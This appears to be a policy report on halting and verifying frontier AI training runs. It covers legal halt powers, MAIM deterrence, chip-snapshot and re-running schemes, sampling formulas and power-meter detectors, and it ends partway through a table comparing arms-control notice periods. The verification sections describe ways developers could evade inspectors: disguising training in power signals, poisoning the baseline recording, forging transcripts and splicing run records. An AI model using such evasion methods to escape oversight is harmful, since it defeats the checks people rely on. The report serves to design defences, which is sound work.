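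The EU comes closest to having a power to halt a training run. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* sets out the Commission's powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but these concern models on the market. The Commission could arguably request a pause in training as a way to reduce a risk, but it must first evaluate the model and find "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk across the EU, and part of the run would pass during that evaluation.

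Under Article 93, the Commission may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requesting measures, and it can make commitments the developer offers there legally binding. A developer could, for example, commit to pausing until it had finished certain tests. The Commission's strongest leverage is access to the EU market, which matters less to a developer that plans to use its model only internally.

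The Defense Production Act, the law behind the 2023 reporting duty, gives the US president broad powers over industry. According to an article in Lawfare, Congress wrote the Act's core powers for steel mills and tank factories, and they fit a dispute over AI safeguards awkwardly. When the article appeared, the Act ran only through September 2026, so its use now depends on a further extension. The export controls that the government used in June might not apply to a company that trains in the United States on its own chips, because it may not be sending the technology to anyone. Amodei's proposal would let the government block dangerous training, but Congress has not passed it.

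China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, let regulators order a company to suspend a public service. The measures exempt research and development that the company does not offer to the public, which covers most training before release. Chinese officials can also pressure a company informally, and the company would probably find it hard to resist in court. Officials might therefore halt a run faster than the written law suggests, but outsiders could not predict this from the rules.

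### SB 1047 and the duty to be able to stop

In 2024, California came close to requiring developers to prepare for a halt. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered new models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under the developer's control. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have needed the same ability for their customers' work.

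Under the bill, the state's attorney general could have asked a judge to order a shutdown, including over violations that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The bill would not have created a regulator with the power to order one at will. Critics worried about open models, whose developers can't shut down copies that other people hold, so the final text limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control.

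Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, when smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, which California adopted a year later, has no shutdown requirement.

Such a duty would improve the odds in the table only slightly, because carrying out an order already takes about a day and most of the response time goes on questions, tests and decisions. It would make the shutdown itself more reliable, since a developer that had rehearsed one would know which checkpoints to secure and whom to call at each data centre. Colgan and colleagues complain that current US proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it, which SB 1047 at least addressed.

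### What a rival state can do

A foreign government can't order a developer to stop, so it has to persuade or pressure the government that can. It might protest, offer to limit its own training in return, or threaten sanctions. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. An offer of mutual restraint is easier to accept before training begins, when neither side has a half-finished model to give up.

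Some strategists expect governments to go further. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival project that endangers their survival. The threats would escalate in steps, from covert interference to open force as a last resort. Their main example of a line rivals must not cross is fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their own successors.

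Critics and defenders disagree about how much time that line leaves. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that waiting for automated research is "as late in the game as one could possibly react", since it might produce superintelligence before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections put months to years between automated research and superintelligence. If a rival took 30 to 150 days to respond, it would always be too late with an interval of three weeks, in time in half of cases with 90 days, and always in time with six months. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if the line proves too late, the same inspections and exchanges of information could support an earlier one.

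Checkpoints also weaken the threat of sabotage. MIRI points out that a developer can return to the last good version after an attack, so sabotage probably delays a project without preventing it. A delay of a few weeks may not deter a state that expects to gain lasting dominance. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can observe more easily. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can slow a project even without stopping it, because the developer has to spend money on protection.

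Deterrence also needs each side to see what the other is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the proposal understates how hard this is. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility could cause early or mistaken escalation, but blame the race to superintelligence itself. A duty to notify would help, since a government that receives a dated, checkable notice has less need to guess. But notice can't fix the problem raised in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which warns that deterrence would become dangerously unstable if projects were so well protected against covert sabotage and cyberattack that only threats of open attack remained.

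Threatened sabotage is a poor substitute for a legal power to halt a training run. When a home government orders a halt, it is known who holds the checkpoint, and the developer can appeal. Sabotage may destroy equipment and provoke retaliation, yet still leave copies of the weights. The state that carries it out also learns little about whether training has resumed.

### Does early notice invite attack?

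A notice of intent might give a hostile state a target and a date, and the longer lead time helps an attacker as much as a regulator. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* suggests that data centres may increasingly become targets for adversaries who want to harm a rival.

The danger a notice adds depends on what the rival already knows. Scher and colleagues judge that sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalent chips are hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find sites a tenth as large. Disclosing the location of such sites therefore reveals little. The run's start date, purpose and expected abilities are more sensitive, and a state that fears being overtaken might act on them before training finishes.

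A notice may also prevent an attack. A government that discovers a large undeclared run may assume the worst, but it has a reason to wait if the run was declared with limits it can check. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could assure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to dominate them. It finds that this is difficult when rivals are already sure of the threat, but that when they are uncertain, assurances may keep their fear below the level that leads to preventive war. Announcing a very large run without limits or inspections, however, could make an attack more likely.

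The rules can reduce the risk by giving each recipient only the information it needs. A home regulator needs the exact site and schedule to halt the run. A rival government needs enough to judge the run's scale and be confident that somebody can stop it. The approximate size, the month of completion and confirmation that inspectors are present might be enough. The draft treaty's joint inspections reveal more to a rival, but they give it a way to stop the run without an attack.

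## Inspecting a run while it is under way

Inspectors who enter a data centre halfway through a training run cannot tell whether it is the run the developer declared just by seeing the chips at work. They also need evidence saved from the first day of the run onward.

### What has to be ready on day 0

| Preparation | If it is missing on day 0 |
|---|---|
| A dated commitment to the starting weights, settings and data | Nobody can prove later what the developer set out to run |
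| Regular checkpoints, with a record of the data used between them | Lost, unless the developer repeats the training |
| Snapshots that the chips save at random moments | Lost |
| Readings from power meters and network taps | Lost |
| A secure place to examine code and data | Governments can build it later if the records survive |
| Inspectors with the right to enter the site | They can come later, but training continues in the meantime |

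The commitment can be a hash, a digital fingerprint like those used to identify checkpoints. The developer hands over the hash on day 0, which doesn't reveal the file's contents, and keeps the file so that inspectors can check months later that nobody has changed it.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its data as it trains, so the developer can't commit to all of the data on day 0. Committing in instalments solves part of this problem. In *SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for checking scientific training runs, the developer divides the run into segments and publishes one hash for all of an epoch's checkpoints when the epoch (a full pass through the data) ends. After the hash is published, a random number that nobody could have known earlier determines which segments are checked. A frontier run may make only a pass or two through its data, so a treaty would need a shorter interval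 between commitments, such as a day.

A secure place for the inspection matters because a developer won't show its code and weights to a rival's inspectors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a "trusted cluster" that both sides guard. The inspectors supply and protect the computers, while the developer controls what information leaves the building. Ideally, only the result leaves, such as whether the run complied.

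A notice of intent 60 days ahead gives inspectors time to travel, install meters and agree on a list of records, but 60 days is too short to invent and build a trusted cluster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) includes such clusters among the projects that must start early, and finds that most of the methods it reviews need years of research first. The equipment therefore has to exist before the notice arrives.

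### Shavit's scheme

The best-known plan for checking training runs is that of Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a 2022 language model. It has six steps:

1. Governments track every specialised AI chip from the factory onwards and keep a directory of owners.
2. At random moments, about once every ten days, each chip's built-in software freezes it briefly and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The software saves a hash of the copy where the owner can't change it.
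3. The developer keeps a transcript of every run, with its settings, its data in order and its checkpoints.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, read the saved hashes and look for signs of tampering.
5. For each hash, the developer provides the matching transcript. On a trusted cluster, the two sides re-run parts of the training to check that it leads to the weights in the snapshot.
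6. Inspectors compare the transcript with the rules, for example on total computation or types of data.

Snapshots of the weights have to be taken at random moments, because a developer who knew the schedule could load weights that reveal no breach just before each one. After a hidden run, the developer has to hand over a transcript that reveals the breach, forge one, or refuse to provide one. Shavit would treat refusal as a sign of guilt, as auditors do.

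The plan depends on inspectors being able to recognise a forged transcript, and Shavit leaves that problem unsolved. A government might use more computation on the forgery than on the original run. The known tests are rules of thumb, and researchers have already defeated some of them. One advantage for inspectors is that the developer must commit to a transcript without knowing which tests they will use.

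The snapshots require chips that their owners can't tamper with. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough. They cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's security technologies, and calculate that replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Chips also run other large programs, such as climate models, and Shavit knew of no simple way to tell these from training. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only the rest.

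### How many chips must inspectors sample?

Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in a hidden run and saved a snapshot of it. Suppose the run uses a share *x* of a site's chips, and each chip saves *f* snapshots a day on average. After *t* days, the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds the evidence is *x*(1 − *e*<sup>−*ft*</sup>). The chance that *n* chips include at least one with evidence is

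*P* = 1 − [1 − *x*(1 − *e*<sup>−*ft*</sup>)]<sup>*n*</sup>.

Shavit uses a fuller version of this formula to calculate how many samples a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. Shavit assumes H100 chips, one snapshot per chip every ten days, and a developer that spreads the run over a year to use as few chips as possible.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Samples a year if the owner has 100,000 chips | Samples a year if the owner has 10 million chips |
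|---|---|---|
| 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 60 | 6,020 |

Larger runs need fewer samples because they occupy more of the chips. Shavit treats the whole world as one owner of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and estimates that runs of about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would require 232,000 samples a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 at the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a more recent count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, which would raise the number of inspectors to about 470 if all the chips were as fast as Shavit assumed.

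These numbers apply to catching a run soon after it ends. Shavit suggests catching one midway by targeting a smaller run and sampling chips continuously. A snapshot proves a breach only if the chip saved it after the run crossed the limit, so the guarantee covers only runs that reach twice the limit.

A duty to declare runs removes most of this delay if the reporting threshold is low. A hidden run on 10,000 of the chips used in earlier examples would pass the draft treaty's reporting threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in 42 minutes, and almost every snapshot after that would be proof of an undeclared run. The same run would take 29 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and snapshots taken before then would not prove that the developer had failed to declare it when required.

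The next table applies the formula to a site with 100,000 chips and the lower threshold, again for a 90% chance of success.

| Day of inspection | Chips in the run that hold a snapshot | Sample needed if 10,000 chips take part | Sample needed if 1,000 chips take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39% | 58 | 585 |
| 10 | 63% | 36 | 364 |
| 30 | 95% | 24 | 242 |

At Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips a year per inspector, or about four per working day, five inspectors could sample 58 chips in three days. A first visit in the first week is therefore practical for a large hidden run. For a small one, waiting until day 30 cuts the work by more than half, but a month passes before the inspection.

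### How often should inspectors visit?

If visits come every *v* days and analysis takes *b* days, a breach that starts just after a visit comes to light at most *v* + *b* days later. To halt a run before it ends, an authority needs

*v* + *b* + *r* ≤ *L*,

where *r* is now the response time counted from the inspectors' finding. The table assumes 14 days of analysis, a 90-day run that begins the day after a visit, and an authority that responds in 15 days.

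| Visits | Breach found by | Training done by then | Response takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | Day 21 | 23% | Day 36 |
| Monthly | Day 44 | 49% | Day 59 |
| Quarterly | Day 104 | 100% | Day 119 |

Inspectors who visit monthly find the breach near the middle of the run, in time to stop the last third of the training. If they visit quarterly, they may not find it until two weeks after the model is finished. The longest interval that still leaves time to stop the run is 61 days, or 46 days if the response takes 30 days.

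For a 30-day run, the same calculation leaves one day between visits. That amounts to keeping inspectors on site, as the draft treaty proposes. Faster analysis would help as much as more frequent visits, since cutting analysis time from 14 days to 4 would allow 11 days between visits.

The calculation assumes that every visit finds the breach. If each visit has a 90% chance of finding it, one breach in ten is missed until the next visit, and with monthly visits those are found around day 74.

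If visits follow a fixed schedule, a cheater could also time a 10-day run to fall between two monthly visits. If inspectors instead came unannounced, with a 1 in 30 chance each day, they would have a 29% chance of arriving during those 10 days. But with surprise visits alone, there is a 36% chance that nobody comes in the first 30 days of a longer run, so a treaty would do best to use both scheduled and surprise visits. Six of the eight sets of treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include inspections at short notice, and seven include inspectors on site.

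### Re-running what the developer declared

A declaration gives inspectors something specific to test. They load a saved checkpoint on the trusted cluster, feed in the recorded data, repeat the training as far as the next checkpoint and compare the results. If a share *q* of the segments is false, checking *k* of them at random catches at least one with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

Checking 59 segments gives a 95% chance of noticing that 5% are false, however long the run is.

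This takes less computation if the developer saves more checkpoints. Suppose the developer divides a 90-day run on 100,000 chips into 10,000 segments of about 13 minutes each. Checking 59 segments from each month would repeat 1.8% of that month's training. To finish in 14 days, the trusted cluster would need about 3,800 similar chips, which would cost around $120 million at the price used earlier. With a tenth as many checkpoints, the cluster would need ten times as many chips.

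Storing checkpoints costs little compared with renting the chips for the run, which costs $432 million. For a model with a trillion weights, 10,000 checkpoints at 2 terabytes each take up 20,000 terabytes. Baker and colleagues use a price of $90 for a 2-terabyte solid-state drive, so storing these checkpoints would cost $900,000. Including the other data needed to resume training would multiply that several times.

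Random checks are likely to miss a small, well-placed falsification. For example, a developer could join the records of two different runs, so that only the segment at the join is false. To catch this, Baker and colleagues recommend running tests that need little computation on every segment. They also draw on a proposal by Choi and others that developers use a provably random data order and starting weights, and that inspectors check whether each checkpoint has memorised the most recent training data. These defences have had only limited testing, and a random data order doesn't suit reinforcement learning.

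Even when the developer is honest, a re-run doesn't match the original exactly. Chips round off their results, and different chips add the same numbers in different orders, so small discrepancies build up. *OVIG* (2026), another re-running scheme, allows a margin for small differences between the weights that an honest developer and an honest checker get. A dishonest developer can try to hide changes within that margin.

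Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, showed that a developer can remove the margin. They fixed the order of every calculation, every piece of data and every exchange between chips, then trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 48 chips for 29.5 days. Anyone can replay any training step on a single ordinary machine and get exactly the same numbers. The developer has to use the method from the first step of the run.

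It made training take about five times as much compute. On the same chips, a 90-day run would take 450 days, which no frontier developer would accept voluntarily. Donaghy and colleagues expect to reduce this overhead, mainly by computing the hashes on the AI chips. *OPEN-1B* used roughly 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, which is below even the draft treaty's reporting threshold.

### Looking for unexplained computation

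Re-running can confirm that declared work took place, but the developer might also have done undeclared work. Inspectors can detect this by comparing the declared work with what the chips could have done, a method Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. In one version, inspectors divide the declared operations by the number a chip can perform in an hour to get the chip-hours that the declared work explains.

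The weak point in checking declared training against a site's chip-hours is the assumed share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Suppose a site with 100,000 chips declares a month of training totalling 1.04 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If inspectors assume 40% of peak speed, the declared training accounts for every chip-hour. But if the chips achieved 45%, a ninth of the chip-hours were left over, enough for 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of hidden training. Inspectors could assume 45% to be safe, but an honest developer who achieved only 40% would then seem to be hiding a ninth of its chip-hours.

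Baker and colleagues conclude that such methods suit rules under which a small amount of undeclared computation does little harm. On a cluster this large, 1% of a month's work is 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the draft treaty's limit for a whole run. The method could support the EU's threshold much more easily.

Power meters can help inspectors detect training. In a typical large run, all the chips calculate together and then exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls with each step. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector for this rhythm and tested it on simulated data. When the operator claimed to be only running finished models and did not try to disguise the training, the detector found at least 96% of training runs, with a 1% false alarm rate. The most effective of eight disguises, which varies the work in each step,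 hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the detector still caught at least 87% of runs that used this disguise.

In small tests, that disguise also increased the computation needed to reach the same loss by 93% to 267%. With that increase, a run that would take 90 days undisguised would take 174 to 330 days on the same chips, so even inspectors who visited only quarterly would find it before it ended.

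Measuring each chip separately gives a faster warning. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The software learned the pattern of permitted work, then flagged anything different. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, after a median of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce over 11,000 false alarms an hour, so a large site would need a way to combine the signals.

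Earlier detectors learned from examples of forbidden training instead. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp's detector identified training with 97% accuracy, but that its detection rate fell as low as 48% for some disguises missing from its examples. For Rahman and Tajdari's detector, Kimpson gives figures of 98% and 43%.

Software that learns from permitted work avoids that problem, but someone who secretly ran training during the first recording could teach it to ignore training. In Kimpson's tests, adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level reduced detection of one disguise to zero, with no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors therefore have to control the chips while they make the first recording.

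In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a device that hashes all data travelling through the cables into or out of a data centre. The operator stores the data, and inspectors can later demand any part of it. If one record in a thousand were false, inspectors who checked 3,200 random records would have a 96% chance of noticing. The device wouldn't prevent hidden training, but it would make it hard to get the results out unnoticed. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months.

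### What inspectors could use now

The methods that are ready to use depend on people. Physical inspection needs no new technology, though according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous. Baker and colleagues add interviews, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence work. A large run involves many people who might talk. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 names 287 contributors, and Google's report on Gemini names 1,254. A government could try to limit a secret project to a few loyal staff, and this will get easier as AI takes over more of the work.

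Giving inspectors more access can also make up for missing technology. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could read the code running on the chips, which requires no new technology but exposes the developer's secrets. For chips that aren't supposed to train large models, they suggest limiting the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. The groups could still answer users' questions in text but couldn't exchange data fast enough to train together efficiently. Inspectors could check the cables by eye and with cameras.

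The technical methods have worked only in simulation, on a single chip or on small models. Baker and colleagues expect determined states to be able to get around them until researchers solve a list of open problems. They propose pilot projects, followed by attacks from expert teams. A treaty that took effect in 2027 would have to rely mainly on visits, interviews and access to code.

### During the run or afterwards?

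Inspectors who check stored records after a run can choose samples from the whole run, take as long as they need and leave the developer's work undisturbed. The prospect of being caught later may also deter a company that faces heavy fines. But if the model itself is dangerous, a check after the run comes too late to stop the model from being trained.

Koopmanschap and Barten make a similar division in their survey between monitoring chips, which can catch forbidden work as it runs, and auditing declared runs, which catches false declarations afterwards. Only three of the eight sets of proposals include re-running declared work, so most are better suited to finding a run that shouldn't exist than to checking whether a declared run followed its plan.

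Later checks also depend on which records the developer keeps. Baker and colleagues suggest that, to protect people's privacy, sensitive data might need to be stored for only a few days. But with quarterly visits and 14 days of analysis, the developer would have to keep the records for at least 104 days.

Power meters could shorten the wait for the next visit. If a meter flags a hidden run within a day and inspectors arrive at once, the run would end on day 30, after 14 days of analysis and a 15-day response, instead of day 59 with monthly visits alone. However, a meter that recognises training can't show whether a declared run is using the declared data. To check that, inspectors have to re-run segments while training continues, using checkpoints that the developer committed to days earlier.

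## Notice periods in arms-control treaties

Governments already warn one another of missile launches, military exercises, nuclear tests and chemical production. The notice they give ranges from one day to more than six months, depending mostly on what the recipient has to do before the event.

| Agreement | Main notice | Purpose | Does it still operate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet launch agreement (1988) | At least 24 hours before a launch | Preventing a false alarm | Yes |
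| Vienna Document (1990, revised 2011) | At least 42 days before a large exercise | Sending observers | Partly |
| Protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1990) | At least 200 days before certain nuclear tests | Installing instruments | Neither side is known to have ended it, but it has had little use |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 60 days before the year, 5 days before additions, 90 days after the year | Planning inspections and checking totals | Yes |

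### One day to prevent a false alarm

The *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (1988) required the United States and the Soviet Union to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. Each notice gives the planned date, launch area and impact area. It stays valid for four days, so a launch crew can wait for better weather without sending another.

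Advance notice of a missile launch is meant to stop anyone mistaking a test for an attack. A day's notice is enough because the recipient only has to pass the message to the people watching its radar screens, though even that can fail. In 1995, Norway announced the launch of a research rocket, but the warning never reached Russia's radar crews, and Russian officers took the rocket for an American missile.

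The agreement has outlasted most other US–Russian arms control. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Miscalculation*, conclude that both countries kept complying after New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. They infer this from the lack of accusations, because most compliance records are confidential. Russia notified the United States before it fired an Oreshnik missile at Ukraine in 2024, so this kind of notice doesn't restrain launches.

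Alberque and colleagues find that modest agreements between two countries last, while broad and intrusive ones tend to fail. In 2000, for example, the United States and Russia agreed to share early-warning data at a joint centre in Moscow, but the centre never opened. A start notice for a training run, giving only its date, place and approximate size, would be about as modest as a launch notice. The draft AI treaty, under which inspectors would see the training code, is much more intrusive.

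China may be reluctant to accept even a modest notice requirement. It has had a launch-notification agreement with Russia since 2009, but according to Alberque and colleagues, it has resisted one with the United States because it worries about operational security and intelligence gathering. It did notify Washington before testing a long-range missile over the Pacific in 2024. The United States and 40 other countries have asked every state to give 24 hours' notice of such launches, as Kurs reports in *USA and 40 other states urge advance warning of intercontinental missile launches*.

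### Six weeks to send observers

The Vienna Document covers the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). A state must give at least 42 days' notice of an exercise with 9,000 or more troops, or 250 or more battle tanks. It must also invite observers if the exercise reaches 13,000 troops, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023).

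Under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, states were expected to give 21 days' notice of military exercises and could choose whether to invite observers. In 1986, states made the invitations compulsory for large exercises and doubled the notice to 42 days. Invited states have 21 days to reply, which leaves three weeks to arrange the visit.

The document makes a large exception for exercises that a commander calls without warning the troops. The state has to notify the others only when such an exercise begins, and it need not invite observers unless the exercise lasts more than 72 hours. A similar exception for unplanned training runs would encourage developers to describe their runs as unplanned.

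The Vienna Document is a political commitment, not a treaty, and it now works only in part. Many states stopped hosting inspections in 2020, citing COVID-19, but electronic data exchanges were continuing in early 2023, according to the Arms Control Association. In December 2026, the head of Russia's arms-control delegation in Vienna questioned whether the OSCE should have any role in a future arms-control mechanism (Sputnik, *Russia Questions Whether OSCE Should Be Involved in Arms Control*, 2026).

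The document also lets states demand an explanation of unusual military activity. Several tried this in April and December 2021 as Russian troops gathered near Ukraine, and Russia invaded the following February. They had months of warning and could see the troops in satellite images, but the document gave them no power to stop the invasion.

### 200 days to install instruments

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, usually called the Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974), bans underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons. Its 1990 protocol lets each side measure the other's larger tests on the spot. For the most direct method, visiting scientists lower cables into a hole near the explosive and record how fast the shock wave travels. They need to know the site months ahead, so the protocol sets out a timetable:

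1. By 1 June each year, each side forecasts how many tests above 35 and 50 kilotons it will hold in the next calendar year.
2. At least 200 days before a test that the other side may check, the testing side gives the date, location, depth and type of rock.
3. Within 20 days, the other side says whether it will come and which methods it will use.
4. If it is coming, the testing side sends a detailed description of the site at least 120 days before the test.
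5. At least 48 hours before the test, the testing side gives the planned time to the second.

Two features of the 200-day notice would suit AI training runs. It has to be accurate only "to the extent and degree of accuracy available at that time", and it states whether the planned yield exceeds 35 or 50 kilotons instead of giving an exact figure. A developer could likewise report months ahead that a run will exceed 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and give the precise total later.

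The protocol also limits late changes. If the testing side moves the test or raises its planned yield above 50 kilotons, the other side gets another 20 days to decide whether to come. If it decides to come, the test can't take place until at least 180 days after that reply. This is a precedent for making a developer start a new notice period when it greatly enlarges a run.

The visitors may take measurements but can't block the test. If their equipment fails, the testing side doesn't have to wait unless that side caused the failure.

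The treaty renews itself every five years unless one side ends it, but the timetable was little used. The rights to check tests began 200 days after the treaty took effect in December 1990. The Soviet Union had held its last test that October, so the timetable covered only about 15 months of American tests before the United States also stopped in September 1992. The two countries had signed the treaty 16 years before it took effect, and a delay that long would hardly work for AI governance.

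### The layered schedule of the Chemical Weapons Convention

Many industrial chemicals can also be used to make weapons. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make some inks and dyes, and also mustard gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists it in Schedule 2, which covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some legitimate uses. Governments must declare any plant that handles more than a tonne of it a year.

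The government sends these declarations to the OPCW, which carries out the Convention's inspections. It must declare planned activities at least 60 days before the calendar year begins, or by 2 November. If a company later adds to its plans, the government must declare the addition at least five days before the work starts. After the year ends, the government has 90 days to declare what actually happened.

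The November forecast lets the OPCW plan its year. The five-day notice keeps the forecast complete, so inspectors who find undeclared work know it is a violation rather than a change of plan. The final declaration gives inspectors totals to compare with the plant's records.

The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, as reproduced by FAS, limits routine inspections to declared plants above ten times the declaration threshold. Each plant gets at most two routine inspections a year, with at least 48 hours' notice before each. The OPCW has to choose plants in a way that companies can't predict, and inspectors can take samples to check for undeclared chemicals.

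Schedule 1 covers the most dangerous chemicals, including nerve agents, and requires more notice. A government must describe a new production facility 180 days before it opens and forecast each year's activities there 90 days before the year begins. Both governments involved in a transfer must report it 30 days ahead. A new facility also can't open until the government and the OPCW have agreed how inspections will work, so the rules include a limited kind of approval.

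The Convention is in force in 193 countries. Its declaration system has changed little, and the OPCW was still updating its guidance 25 years after the Convention took effect (*Declarations Handbook 2013*, 2022).

Applied to AI, the Schedule 2 timetable would close the worst gap in the quarterly reports that the United States proposed in 2024. The authority would learn of an unplanned run five days before it starts, instead of up to 90 days afterwards, and so 95 days before a 90-day run ends. Developers would give 60 to 424 days' notice of planned runs, depending on when in the year the runs began.

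The annual report on past activities would work less well for AI training. If a run ended on 1 January, its developer could wait until 31 March of the following year to report it, and might have trained several more models by then. A separate report on the day each run ends would be more useful, and the annual total could still be checked against the number of chip-hours available.

### How fast could material become a weapon?

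The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to detect any diversion of material to weapons. It bases its inspections on two quantities defined in its *Safeguards Glossary*. A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. *Conversion time* is how long the state would need to turn its material into the metal parts of a weapon.

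The IAEA puts conversion time at 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, and 1 to 3 weeks for pure compounds such as plutonium oxide. It allows 1 to 3 months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. For these estimates, the IAEA cautiously assumes that the state already has every factory it needs and has tested the process.

The IAEA's rule, quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, is that detection time should roughly match conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into weapon components. In practice, the IAEA has traditionally aimed to detect diversion of unused plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month. A state that already had either material in metal form could finish the components in a third of that time.

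For AI, the equivalent of conversion time is the time a developer needs to get from what it already has to a dangerous model. The table gives estimates of this time based on figures from earlier examples: four months to build a data centre, 90 days of pretraining and 22 days of post-training. The estimates assume that the model becomes dangerous only when post-training is complete.

| What the developer already has | Time to a dangerous model (days) | Latest detection if a response takes 30 days |
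|---|---|---|
| Chips, but no data centre | 232 | Within 202 days |
| Data centre and tested design | 112 | Within 82 days |
| Checkpoint from day 60 of pretraining | 52 | Within 22 days |
| Base model | 22 | Too late |
| Finished weights | Less than 1 | Too late |

The last column departs from the IAEA's rule because detection that takes as long as conversion leaves no time to respond. An AI authority should therefore subtract its response time from the conversion time when it sets its detection deadline. If it can't respond before a base model becomes dangerous, it has to control base models before anyone diverts them.

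A significant quantity for AI could be a number of chips. About 8,000 of the chips used in earlier examples could perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a year, and about 80 could perform 10<sup>24</sup>, the draft treaty's limit. Inspectors can count chips and notice if some are missing.

However, the number would need frequent revision. The amount of plutonium a bomb needs depends on physics, but nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model takes, and better algorithms keep reducing it. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, 8,000 chips would fall to fewer than 900 in two years. If a developer used the gains to train faster, the 112 days in the table would fall to about 37 in one year, and an authority that needed 30 days to respond would have to detect the run within a week.

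Weights also differ from plutonium in that a thief can copy them without removing anything, so inspectors who checked the inventory afterwards would find every file in place.

The IAEA asks states to provide preliminary information about a new nuclear facility as soon as they decide to build it. Until the early 1990s, the usual deadline was 180 days before nuclear material arrived, when construction could be almost complete. Notice at the decision stage would also work well for large AI training runs.

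That difference led to a dispute with Iran, which announced in 2007 that it was returning to the 180-day rule. In 2009, it told the IAEA about an enrichment plant it was building inside a mountain at Fordow. Iran argued that it had given notice early enough, while the agency held that Iran couldn't change the rule by itself and should have reported the plant earlier. An AI treaty that requires notice when an early decision is made should therefore specify which document or payment proves that the decision was made.

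### Which treaty resembles which AI notice?

A start notice resembles a launch notice if its purpose is to reassure a rival. During a pause in frontier training, for example, it could show that a small permitted run is not the start of a secret programme. The recipient does not need time to travel or install equipment.

Sending inspectors requires a notice of intent about 42 days ahead, as in the Vienna Document. Installing instruments takes longer, but 200 days before a run, the notice period in the nuclear protocol, a developer knows little about it. However, a data centre hosts many runs, whereas each nuclear test needs a new hole. Governments could therefore require notice when a company decides to build a data centre, and install power meters and network taps before the first run there.

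Completion reports resemble the chemical declarations on past activities, since both let inspectors check totals. Milestone reports have no close match among these notices, because a missile flight lasts about half an hour and a nuclear explosion lasts a fraction of a second, too short for a report partway through. The nearest equivalent is the IAEA's practice of checking a plant's inventory between annual counts.

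None of these notice periods was designed for halting the activity. The next table shows how well they would work for halting a 90-day training run, assuming, as before, that an authority takes between 30 and 150 days to respond, with every length equally likely.

| Notice borrowed from | Lead time (days) | Halted before training starts | Halted by day 60 | Halted by day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
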